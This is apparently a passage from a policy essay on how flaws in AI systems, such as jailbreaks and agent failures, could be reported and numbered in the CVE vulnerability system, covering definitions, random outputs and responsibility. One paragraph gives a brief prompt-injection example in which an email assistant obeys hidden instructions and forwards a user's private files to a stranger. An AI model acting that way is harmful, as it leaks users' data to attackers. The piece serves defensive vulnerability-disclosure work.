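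Under that definition, people first have to agree on the policy. One company may forbid its chatbot to write insults while another allows them in fiction, so the same reply could be a flaw in one product but not the other. If only the developer's written policy counted, a company could reduce its flaw count by promising less. The definition prevents this by including implicit policies, but that also leaves more room for argument.

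Jailbreaks are hard to classify even under CVE's narrower definition. The CVE Program's rules advise against listing a way round an "inherently imperfect" defence unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or was built with a specific mistake. A chatbot's safeguards will probably never stop every harmful request, so a developer could argue that a jailbreak only shows their normal limits. The researcher could answer that a safeguard people can bypass without expertise is fundamentally ineffective.

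NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers should generally go to applications and the software that runs models, not to the models. In its view, memorised data and bias are statistical properties of a model, and developers should deal with them when they design applications. NVIDIA makes models, so it would benefit from having fewer flaws recorded against them. But a working group that reported to the CVE Board in October 2025 also found that most problems arise in applications. The group was drafting guidance on when flaws in AI products should get a CVE number.

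The existing CVE list contains few AI flaws. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to sort about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 and classified roughly 2,000 (1.57%) as relevant to AI. About two-thirds of those were traditional software flaws. The number is probably small because people had no reason to send most AI-specific flaws to CVE, though such flaws may also have been rare.

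### Why an AI flaw is harder to reproduce and number

A software flaw usually produces the same result each time under the same conditions, but a language model's output is partly random, so a harmful reply may appear only sometimes. If a prompt produces a harmful reply in 15% of attempts, a developer who tries it five times has a 44% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may honestly tell the researcher that the flaw doesn't exist. Researchers are therefore asked to state in the standard report how often a harmful reply appears.

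The developer also needs to know what the researcher tested. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues give the example of Claude, which comes in different models, versions and modes. People can use it on Anthropic's website, through a programming interface or inside another company's product, and each route may add its own instructions and safeguards. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or provide an open text box for the rest. By the time an engineer identifies the system, the company may have replaced it.

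Numbering flaws requires deciding where one ends and another begins. CVE's main test is whether people can fix two problems independently, which a programmer can usually tell by reading the code. But if a researcher finds 100 wordings of the same jailbreak and retraining the model stops 60 of them, it's hard to say whether she found one flaw, two or 100. If the same wording also works on a rival's model that shares no code with the first, CVE's rules would normally call for separate numbers, although a single report would be more useful to people trying to understand the problem.

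It may also be unclear who should fix the flaw. Suppose an email assistant reads a message with hidden instructions and forwards the user's private files to a stranger. The assistant's maker can blame the model for obeying the instructions, and the model's developer can blame the assistant's maker for giving the model access to the files. CVE already has this problem with ordinary software. The CVE Board has heard that in urgent cases numbering authorities often say that another authority is responsible, and a trial process for deciding who takes responsibility has handled more than ten such cases. AI products built from several companies' parts will probably need such a process much more often.

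The lack of a patch doesn't by itself prevent an AI agent's failure from getting a vulnerability identifier, because CVE's rules recommend assigning one whether or not a fix exists. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Muncaster that agent failures have "no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish", and he is often right about the patch. The larger obstacle to assigning identifiers is that two people may not agree that they have seen the same failure. CVE's rules also advise against numbering flaws in products that were never publicly available, which would exclude many of the problems that METR and other evaluators look for in developers' internal models.

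CVE can keep numbering conventional flaws in AI products. For failures of behaviour, a shared system could number each report instead of each flaw, and group reports that seem to describe the same problem. Each report would record the version, the date, the access route and the failure rate. Editors could merge or split groups as they learned more, so they wouldn't have to decide at the start whether 100 wordings of a prompt had exposed one flaw or many.

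Somebody would have to pay those editors. At a CVE forum in July 2026, participants said that AI tools were already increasing the work of checking, fixing and numbering software flaws (CVE Program, 2026). Lindsey Cerkovnik, then at CISA, had warned in the spring that some AI tools found valid flaws while others found "things with less value" (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*). An AI flaw centre would face the same extra work, and chatbots have far more users who might send in a complaint. OSVDB's three main volunteers could not sustain a thousand entries a month, so a centre that opened without paid staff would probably fall behind quickly, whatever its rules on vendors.
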